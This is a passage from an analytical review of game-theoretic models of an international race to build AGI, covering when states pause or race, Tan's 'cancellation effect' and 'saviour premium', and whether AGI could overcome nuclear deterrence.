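Less hostility makes the race safer. So does a higher μ, because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same for companies that divide a fixed pool of resources. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. With μ at 10 and h at 1, the chance of disaster is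 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's strength, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own strength or everyone's depends on the other numbers, as the second and third rows show.

### When does it help to know the rival's strength?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker of two states win some of the time, because research also involves luck. In this model, a race is decisive if a small lead in performance reliably brings victory. A state that is 0.1 ahead has a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 73% chance when it is 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because dropping a precaution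 improves a state's odds by more.

When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less. Others discover that they are nearly level and drop their precautions to get ahead. If capabilities stay secret, the danger comes from weak states, which know they are probably behind and gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer in less decisive races and secrecy is safer in very decisive ones. In their main simulation, with hostility at 0.9, secrecy becomes safer once decisiveness rises above about 6. Nearly level rivals have the most to gain from cutting corners in a decisive race, and they become careful fastest as luck begins to matter more.

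Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US began a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In their view, credible information might have prevented this race. They use Sputnik to illustrate the opposite danger. This public Soviet success showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later.

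These cases fit the model loosely. The Air Force believed its estimate, so Washington acted as a state that thought it was far behind, but in the model a state that *knows* it is far behind competes less. The build-up also involved making more missiles rather than making a new technology less safely.

Their account of the atomic bomb is a closer parallel to AI. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the US could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it then increased funding and secrecy. If the path to AGI becomes clearer in the same way, the race will become more decisive, and publishing progress could provoke rivals instead of reassuring them.

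### A model in which a country may pause alone

Neither of these models lets a catastrophe be worse than the worst possible defeat. At maximum hostility, a government would be indifferent between human extinction and a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove this limit in a model of two states racing to superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses, and the result depends on five quantities:

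- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard, with 0 for an even match.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, when it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- **The severity of catastrophe (K)** is measured against the value of a safe win. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − W, and a catastrophe −K.
- **The danger of racing (d)** is the chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. Roussel and colleagues set it at 15%, and at zero if a pausing state wins.
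- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** determines how much luck affects the result.

In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one of the states always builds superintelligence, so σ measures uncertainty about which state wins. The paper instead describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. σ is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

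If both states choose the same pace, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gets a speed boost, k = d/σ, which multiplies its odds of winning by exp(k). If d = 0.15 and σ = 0.1, then k = 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5 times, which turns a 50% chance of winning into an 82% chance.

Each state has two thresholds. The lower one is the severity above which it pauses if its rival pauses too, and the higher one is the severity above which it pauses even if its rival races. The last two columns give the values with W at 1 and σ at 0.1:

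| A state pauses if K is above | Formula | No gap | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | (W/d)(1 − exp(−k))(1 − P) − 1 | 1.59 | Below 0 |
| Frontrunner, even if the laggard races | ((1 − d)W/d)(exp(k) − 1)(1 − P) − 1 | 8.86 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | (W/d)(1 − exp(−k))P − 1 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| Laggard, even if the frontrunner races | ((1 − d)W/d)(exp(k) − 1)P − 1 | 8.86 | 16.4 |

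There are four possible outcomes, depending on the value of K: both states race ("Preemption"), both pause ("Safe Harmony"), only the frontrunner pauses ("Subversion"), or mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable and trust determines which one occurs ("Trust").

### Two level countries

With no gap, the payoffs to each country at three levels of severity are:

| Country | Rival | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
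|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

When K is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When K is 5, each country should do what it expects the other to do. When K is 10, each should pause even if it is sure the other will race.

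The threshold of 1.6 comes from the case where the rival pauses. Racing then raises a country's chance of a *safe* win from 50% to 69.5%, but it also creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. The 19.5-point gain is worth the danger only if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

Pausing against a racing rival is much harder to justify. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, the rival still wins 82% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12.3%, while the pausing country's chance of a safe win falls from 42.5% to 18.2%. A country should therefore pause alone only if K is above about 8.9. The philosopher quoted earlier, who thought it conservative to call doom nine times as bad as victory is good, would narrowly favor doing so.

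A smaller prize lowers both thresholds. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, they fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2, which gives luck a larger role, lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. The second threshold falls so far because more luck gives a country that pauses a better chance of still winning.

### One country ahead

With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both choose the same pace. If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner should pause at any severity, because racing would raise its chance of winning to 97% but lower its chance of winning safely to about 83%.

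If the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, the frontrunner's chance of a safe win falls from 75% to 62%, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to 5.7%. The frontrunner's pause cuts that risk by more than half, while a pause by one of two level countries cuts it by less than a fifth. This is why the frontrunner's threshold drops from 8.9 to 1.35.

The laggard sees a different bargain. If the frontrunner pauses, racing more than triples the laggard's chance of winning, from 12% to 38%. It passes up this opportunity only if K is above 3.56. The outcomes are therefore:

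- **K below 1.35:** both race, although the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did.
- **K between 1.35 and 3.56:** the frontrunner pauses alone.
- **K above 3.56:** both pause.

Trust doesn't matter in this case, because above 3.56 the laggard knows that the frontrunner will pause out of self-interest, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. With these values of d and σ, trust matters only when the gap is below about 0.13, where the frontrunner would win an equal race less than 79% of the time.

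A gap between two countries can make it easier or harder for both to pause. If K is 5, two level countries need to trust each other to pause, while two unequal ones both pause without any trust. If K is 2.5, two level countries could pause together if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.2 the laggard would race even with trust.

### Why restraint can work alone here

In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the full harm even if only one races. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on which country wins, so a careful country makes both safer by staying in the contest.

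*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that definition, a country that slows down while its rival races always loses security, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so it can't show whether fear of one would change the choice. The formula describes leaders who see defeat as an immediate threat and loss of control as a remote one.

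Roussel and colleagues' result depends heavily on what they mean by a pause. In their moratorium, two "pausing" states continue until one of them builds superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe, so it is effectively a slow, safe race. If a country that paused instead built nothing, a rival that raced would be certain to win, and the chance of catastrophe would be 15% whether or not the country also raced. Pausing alone would give up a 42.5% chance of a safe win without reducing the danger, so it could not be justified however severe the catastrophe. The threshold of 8.9 would no longer exist, and Abraham and colleagues' conclusion would hold again.

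A mutual ban could still be stable, depending on how much leaders value a world without superintelligence. If they value it at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory, neither would break the ban as long as K is above 2.3. That threshold falls to 0.3 if they value it at 0.8 and rises to 4.3 if they value it at 0.2. Self-interest can therefore support a real moratorium between countries that trust each other. The stronger claim that each country would pause whatever the other did holds only if pausing means developing carefully while staying in the race.

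Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues worked out that each state does less for safety when the loser's precautions also count, because its own caution protects it from only part of the danger. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, hostility is 0.9, and neither state knows its capability, safety falls by up to 45%.

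### How firm are the numbers?

A single parameter, d, sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gives. Raising the danger from 15% to 30% therefore also doubles the speed boost. This has a strange effect on two level countries, which becomes clear if the speed boost stays at its original value while only the danger changes:

| Chance of catastrophe if a racer wins | Thresholds when speed rises with danger | Thresholds when speed stays the same |
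|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

In each pair, the first number is the severity above which a country pauses if its rival does, and the second is the severity above which it pauses even if its rival races. When speed rises with danger, a more dangerous race makes a country less willing to pause alone, because a racing rival becomes harder to beat. When speed stays the same, more danger lowers both thresholds.

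*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) treats speed and danger as separate. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the prize is large and near, its formulas favour safe development once the chance of disaster exceeds 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off with safe development, but competition favours unsafe development. In this model, a disaster harms only the developers who took the risk, so these percentages don't carry over to a shared catastrophe. The distinction between speed and danger still applies, because a government could skip a precaution that takes years and adds little safety, or one that takes a week and adds a lot.

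The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues cite a median estimate of about 5% for human extinction, and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% put the chance of comparably grave outcomes at 10% or more. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. 15% is reasonable within that range, but these forecasts cover advanced AI in general, while the model's figure should include only the extra danger from racing. If a careful pace still carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, pausing would remove less danger than the model assumes.

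Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same K, though they expect differences in belief to matter, and their formulas show how. Suppose two countries are level, and one puts K at 10 and the other at 3. The first pauses whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it pauses too, because 3 is above 1.6. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one leader's greater fear could not have this effect. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard's belief matters most, because a laggard that puts K at 3 will race however frightened the frontrunner is.

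The thresholds are best read as a guide to direction. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the plain-language account by the research group itself, Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, likewise treats whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today as a separate question. Roussel and colleagues argue that K is moving in the right direction because leaders' fear is rising, but the evidence for that rise needs to be examined separately.

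### Should the leader try to pull further ahead?

Supporters of an American lead often argue that it would let the US be more cautious. Anthropic makes a version of this argument and says that a US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead does make the frontrunner much more willing to pause, but it also raises the severity at which the laggard will join, from 1.6 to 3.6 in the example. An American lead would therefore make the US more willing to pause but could make China less willing.

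The size of the lead also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a risky technology grows over time. Each state can use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. When hostility is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. The worst case is when hostility is high and the laggard is close enough to win by taking a risk. It then gambles on technology it barely understands. In this case the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can compete just as well with a safer version.

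In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that is far behind may still race, but its racing does little harm. If it has a 1% chance of winning when both countries pause, racing raises that to about 4%, and the chance of catastrophe is less than 1%.

A leader can also use its lead to wait for safety research while the follower catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies that can pause, whether the leader waits depends on what it expects the follower to do once they are level. In one example with a middling level of risk, a leader whose rival will never slow down races, because racing at once gives it a slightly higher payoff (0.345) than waiting (0.340). If it expects the rival to slow down once they are level, waiting is better. But if safety research is very far behind, even a leader with a cooperative rival keeps racing, because the wait would be too long.

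Some experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but increased a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. After the first round, the best predictor of an unsafe choice among the 338 participants was an unsafe choice by their opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead.

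In the planned comparison, behaviour did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. The effect of position came from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, players who were ahead were less likely to make an unsafe choice, but this result was statistically significant only after accounting for each player's first move. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment is better evidence about the fear of losing ground than about how people respond to a shared catastrophe.

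## Can a more dangerous technology fail to slow the race?

In most of the models described so far, governments that fear a catastrophe enough have a reason to hold back, at least if they trust their rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026), the finance researcher David Tan argues instead that if a catastrophe would hit everyone, its size has no effect on the decision to deploy AGI, so even the prospect of extinction would not slow the race.

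### How the catastrophe drops out

Two countries compete, and the game ends when one of them deploys AGI. Tan calls that country the leader and the other the follower. If the AGI is aligned, which has probability π, the two divide a prize of V, and the follower's share is h. If the AGI is unaligned, each country loses D. The leader also pays an investment cost of I. The expected payoffs are:

- **Leader:** (1 − h)πV − (1 − π)D − I
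- **Follower:** hπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. To find the point at which a country is indifferent between leading and following, Tan sets the two payoffs equal, and the catastrophe drops out. He calls this the "cancellation effect". What remains gives the deployment threshold, above which leading is better than following:

V = I / ((1 − 2h)π)

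The break-even threshold is the prize at which the leader's own expected payoff reaches zero, so that deployment is worth its risk:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − h)π)

Between the two thresholds is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a country deploys AGI although it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose the investment is 1, the follower gets no share of the prize, the chance of alignment is 50% and each country loses 100 in a catastrophe. The deployment threshold is 1/0.5 = 2, and the break-even threshold is 51/0.5 = 102. If the prize is 50, the leader can expect 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 and the follower −50. A country that expects its rival to deploy would rather lose 26 than 50, so it deploys first. If each country lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, the payoffs would be −476 and −500, and leading would still be better by 24. In a version for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes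 that the danger becomes a "cost of doing business".

This result holds even if the two governments disagree about the danger. Each compares its own two payoffs, so its estimate of D cancels out regardless of what the other believes.

Two of the paper's formulas are wrong, though its conclusions still hold. Tan's condition for the suicide region to exist includes V, the current size of the prize, which cannot affect where the two thresholds lie. The correct condition is D > hI/((1 − 2h)(1 − π)), which any positive D satisfies if the follower gets no share. Tan also subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when he measures the region's width, and then gives the result the wrong sign. The width does grow with D, by one point for each extra point of D in the example.

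In this basic version of the model, a more severe catastrophe (a larger D) raises the break-even threshold but leaves the deployment threshold unchanged. Countries therefore deploy neither sooner nor later than before, but their expected payoff when they do is lower.

The *likelihood* of catastrophe does have some effect, because an unaligned AGI brings its maker no prize. If the chance of alignment falls from 50% to 10%, the deployment threshold rises from 2 to 10. This deters deployment only weakly, since the break-even threshold rises from 102 to 910. Safety research, by raising the chance of alignment, also lowers the deployment threshold. Stafford and colleagues find a similar effect in their model, where a safety improvement can increase total risk by tempting states to deploy more dangerous versions of a technology.

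Tan blames the race mainly on the winner taking everything, but giving the follower a share removes the suicide region only if the split is almost equal. With a share of 40%, the region runs from 10 to 170, which is wider than before, and it closes only when the share reaches about 49.5%. The deployment threshold is low because deploying AGI costs so little compared with the prize. (Tan's remedies, sharing the prize and making the leader liable for unsafe deployment, belong to the later discussion of measures.)

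### The saviour premium

So far both countries have had the same chance of building an aligned AGI. Suppose instead that a government thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40%. It then has another reason to go first, because its victory would make a catastrophe less likely. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D × (π for its own AGI − π for the rival's). Raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the premium from 10 to 100.

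The premium lowers the deployment threshold, which becomes (I − premium)/π for a country whose rival would get no share. In the example this is (1 − 10)/0.5 = −18, so the country would deploy an AGI with no value to keep the rival from deploying first. With D at 100, a difference of one percentage point offsets the whole investment. Here a more severe catastrophe speeds up the race, and the government most afraid of it has the most reason to hurry. Both governments can also believe that their own AGI is safer, though at most one can be right.

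Tan's examples are companies. He cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's decision to found xAI as a corrective to what Musk considered misaligned AI at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has since supplied a clearer case. Its safety policy used to include a promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, but the company replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the main justification was that the danger depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic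 and Google DeepMind had both suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Tan describes this reasoning, but a company that wanted to keep up for profit could give the same explanation. The statements therefore show that the argument is popular, but are weaker evidence of how much it drives decisions.

Governments also talk about rescuing the world, though usually from a danger other than losing control of AGI. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, casting the two countries in those roles. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI. These officials fear a Chinese victory, and in Tan's model that fear makes the prize larger. It would add to the saviour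 premium only if they also thought that Chinese developers were more likely than American ones to lose control of AGI.

### Would a limited disaster slow the race?

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of extinction, will not slow the race unless it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance through liability rules. His examples of such events, which many people expect to frighten governments into cooperating, are a trading system that sets off a financial crash, a program that cuts power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid, and terrorists who use an open model to make a new pathogen. A disaster might persuade both sides that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect the deployment threshold. A country that trusts its own AGI more than its rival's would speed up.

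This assumes that a disaster changes only estimates of severity. It would probably also change a government's view of how safe each side's systems are, so its effect would depend on who had the accident. Suppose a government thought both sides had a 50% chance of alignment, then an accident in one of its own laboratories lowered its estimate for its own AGI to 40%. The saviour premium would become −10, and the government's deployment threshold would rise from 2 to (1 + 10)/0.4 = 27.5. If an accident on the other side instead lowered its estimate for the rival's AGI to 40%, the threshold would fall below zero. So even within Tan's model, a warning shot can slow the country where it happens while speeding up the other. The later discussion of leaders' fear covers how governments reacted to the incidents of 2026.

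### What would the rival do if left alone?

Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, where greater danger does produce more caution. A country considering a nuclear first strike compares it with waiting, which Tan values at 0 because both sides survive. Let π be the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, a threshold that rises with D.

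With the numbers from the example, this threshold is 102, the same as the break-even threshold for AGI when the follower gets no share, because the formula is the same. The two technologies differ in Tan's paper only because he assumes that a nuclear rival will hold its fire if nobody attacks it, while an AGI rival will deploy regardless of what the other side does.

His defence of the assumption is that nobody can retaliate against a country with an aligned AGI, so nothing deters the rival from building one. But the rival has to worry about its own AGI as well. If the prize is 50, deploying against a country that would have waited costs the rival 26, when it could have lost nothing. Adding the possibility that both countries wait, with a payoff of 0, gives this table for one country:

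| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0 | −50 |
| Country deploys | −26 | −38 |

(The −38 assumes that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first and only the winner pays for the investment.)

This is a coordination game. Tan compares leading with following, so his argument is correct but covers only the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, where the rival also waits, the catastrophe doesn't cancel out of the comparison, because waiting avoids it. The country should wait if it thinks the rival is more than 32% likely to wait too. If D rises to 1,000, that threshold falls to 2.5%. So if mutual waiting is possible, greater severity strongly favours restraint.

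The same is true of a government that would deploy its AGI because it thinks its rival's is less likely to be aligned. Suppose it puts the chance of alignment at 50% for its own AGI and 40% for its rival's. To wait, it needs to be 40% confident that the rival will wait too if D is 100, but only 12% confident if D is 1,000. A higher D gives it more reason to pre-empt a rival that is going to deploy, but it has no reason to pre-empt one that will wait.

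The size of the prize determines what kind of game the countries are in:

| Value of the prize | If the rival is sure to deploy | If both countries could wait |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 2 to 102 | Deploy | Coordination game |
| 102 to 202 | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 202 | Deploy | Both prefer a race to waiting |

If waiting is possible, the whole suicide region is a coordination game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the boundary in the same place, with a prisoner's dilemma becoming a stag hunt where building alone stops being worth the danger. This is Tan's break-even threshold without the investment cost. The third row is more troubling for supporters of restraint, because each country would gain by deploying against a rival that waited, although both would be better off if neither deployed. The upper limit of 202 is the prize at which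 deployment would be worthwhile for an authority that counted both countries' losses.

Tan therefore disagrees with Abraham and colleagues less than the two conclusions suggest. The danger also cancels in Abraham and colleagues' model once the rival races, but they consider what happens if the rival holds back too, and conclude that a large enough danger makes restraint stable. Tan explains the difference by saying that they describe the period before a race starts, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default". This is a fair account, but it means that his model can't show whether the race is avoidable, only what follows if it isn't.

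### Can both countries wait?

Tan could reply that mutual waiting is an outcome on paper only, so whether two rivals could really keep it up matters.

Waiting would make a race less dangerous, because Tan assumes that the chance of alignment rises with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose that seven years of research bring it to 50%. By his formula, every further seven years halve the remaining chance of misalignment, so the chance of alignment is 75% after 14 years and 87.5% after 21. If the prize stays at 50 and D at 100, a race is worth −38 to each country after seven years, −6.75 after 14 and 8.9 after 21, so both gain by waiting unless they are very impatient. Tan's model leaves this gain out of the decision because it compares leading and following at a single moment, with the same chance of alignment for both.

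But a joint wait is fragile. Suppose the countries agree to hold back for 21 years and then compete. Just before the deadline, a country that deploys in secret can expect about 30, compared with 8.9 if it keeps the agreement. The rival knows this and wants to move earlier still, so the agreement unravels, like cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Dropping the deadline doesn't solve the problem, because once the chance of alignment passes 67%, deploying alone is worth more than waiting for ever. This is a better argument for Tan's conclusion than the cancellation effect because it doesn't assume that the rival will deploy, though it relies on a country being able to deploy before its rival notices and responds.

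Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found that a winner-takes-all contest doesn't always produce a rush. Tan builds on this model, in which two firms compete for a patent that only one can win. Under some conditions, one firm rushes to invest before the other, but under others both wait longer than a firm without competitors would, because each fears that investing would start a race. An investment can start a race only if the rival has time to join in, whereas in Tan's model the first deployment ends the game.

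*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also models companies that race at a loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain this much as Tan does. A rival's AGI could doom a company whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Yet they find that if one company credibly commits to a slower and safer pace, its competitors should slow down too (University of Chicago, 2026). In their model, part of the danger doesn't affect a company's choice because the company faces it either way, but each company's pace still affects what the others do.

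A follower might also learn from the leader's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may delay their own AI to watch how a rival's performs. Tan leaves out this benefit of waiting, but it applies only to failures that the follower survives.

### What would show which case holds?

Tan points out that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of extinction. This fits his model. But the two governments could also have sped up because they were in a coordination game and distrusted each other, or because they didn't believe the warnings, so the acceleration alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

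The response to a slowdown would be more informative. If one country credibly slowed down and the other followed, Tan's assumption about the rival would be false. Alvin Wang Graylin already rejects that assumption in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, where he dismisses the belief that China would carry on if the US slowed down. If the other country carried on, the cause could still be distrust, so offering a pause that both sides could verify would be a better test. A government that refused the offer would probably think the prize worth the danger, which would put it above the break-even threshold. We also don't know how companies would respond if a competitor paused, because Anthropic dropped its promise before any developer had paused alone.

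It would also help to know how long the last steps to AGI take and how visible they are. Tan expects monitoring to matter because a country that can confirm its rival is years from being able to deploy no longer has to pre-empt it and can wait until deployment is worth the risk. In the example, this raises the country's threshold from 2 to 102. He adds that monitoring could backfire near the end, when a laggard that sees its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe AGI in self-defence. If the final steps take months and leave visible signs, such as the movement of large numbers of chips, the other side has time to respond and a joint wait could last. If they take days inside an existing data centre, the unravelling argument is much stronger.

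The American atomic bomb project is one case in which a government considered a danger to everyone on Earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. According to Stafford and colleagues, the scientists still worried about this when they tested the bomb in 1945, and fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for building it. The case would support Tan only if the Americans had gone ahead while believing that the test was not worth the risk. Their calculations had put the probability of such a disaster very low, so they may have thought that it was.

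## How large is the prize for building AGI first?

Anyone who models the race has to assume a value for the prize, because nobody can measure it. Only the gap between the payoffs for coming first and second affects the decision to race. If the country that came second got nearly the same benefits soon afterwards, AGI could transform every economy on Earth and still give neither country much reason to hurry.

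In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner:

- weapons and cyberattacks that no other state can stop
- a shield against even a large nuclear strike
- economic growth fast enough to change the balance of power
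- the means to manipulate a rival's politics

Control of technical standards would add less to the prize. All of these gains are worth more if the winner's lead keeps growing, so people who argue that the prize is decisive usually start with AI that improves AI.

### Could a small lead become a huge one?

If each AI system speeds up the research needed to build a better one, the result could be an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways this feedback loop could work. AI could write better algorithms, design better chips, or help factories make more chips.

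Whether this makes a lead decisive depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose that one country starts six months before its rival, that both then follow the same path, and that the first doubling of their AI's ability takes six months:

| Each later doubling takes | Leader's advantage after 6 months | Leader's advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 2 times | 33 times, just before the end of the first year |
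| The same time | 2 times | 2 times, for as long as the trend lasts |
| Twice as long as the one before | 2 times | 1.2 times, after two years |

The follower is six months behind in every row. In the top row, the leader's AI doubles six times before the follower's doubles once, although shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow the leader at some point. In the bottom row, the six-month lag soon hardly matters.

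Rendall and colleagues think the loop may already be in its early stages, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Neither piece of evidence shows which row is right. AI could do a growing share of the research in all three, and progress would still slow down if the difficulty of the remaining problems grew faster than AI's ability to solve them.

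Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to expect something like the bottom row. Extra computing power and data seem to bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. They accept that better algorithms might avoid diminishing returns, since training a model more efficiently needs no extra chips, but those gains could also shrink with each step.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how large a lead would have to be. They find it plausible that a decisive advantage depends on the gap between countries' AI systems, whereas supporters of racing tend to imagine a threshold at which an AI beats everything weaker than itself. If AI advances through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. An intelligence explosion could create a large enough gap, but it would also make the AI harder to control,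 and no country gains a decisive advantage from an AI that nobody controls.

These arguments make a decisive prize less likely, but even a small chance of one can make the average prize large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that coming first is worth 1,000 points more than coming second, and that otherwise it is worth only 10 more. The average difference is still 109 points. Sceptics therefore have to show that world domination is close to impossible, and their most serious attempt concerns nuclear weapons.

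### Would AGI overcome nuclear weapons?

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability has to be sudden, because otherwise other states would keep up or intervene. It also has to leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate.

The political scientist James Fearon, who wrote another paper in the RAND collection, thinks AGI is unlikely to do this. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not helped make it disarm. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting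 a higher risk of nuclear war. A richer country with better drones can lose that auction to one that cares more about the outcome.

To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped nearly all of them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Suppose there are 100 targets, and each attack succeeds or fails independently. A 99% success rate against each target gives only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Raising that chance to 99% requires a success rate of 99.99% against each target.

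AGI might well raise the attack's success rate, but Fearon makes the stronger point that the attacker could not know that rate. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, and a simulation depends on its assumptions. The defender can also add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. A successful cyberattack would probably disable those systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

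A near-perfect defence looks even harder. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the number of objects to track. A state whose missiles could no longer get through might smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia has already worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

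Rendall and colleagues reply that nobody can know the limits of what a superintelligence could do. They suggest that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also argue, against Fearon, that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is a good reason not to be certain, but it does little to support racing. Fearon answers that if AGI might be able to do anything, racing to get it first makes little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough to let people trust even their own government with it. An AI so far beyond human understanding would also be very hard for its makers to control.

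A better reply is that countermeasures take time. A country cannot build new submarines in a month, so the sudden arrival of AGI might leave it exposed for a while. The attacker would also need time, because a weapon design has to go through engineering, manufacturing and training before anyone can use it. The military prize is therefore largest if AI can also build things quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt this, at least in the short term.

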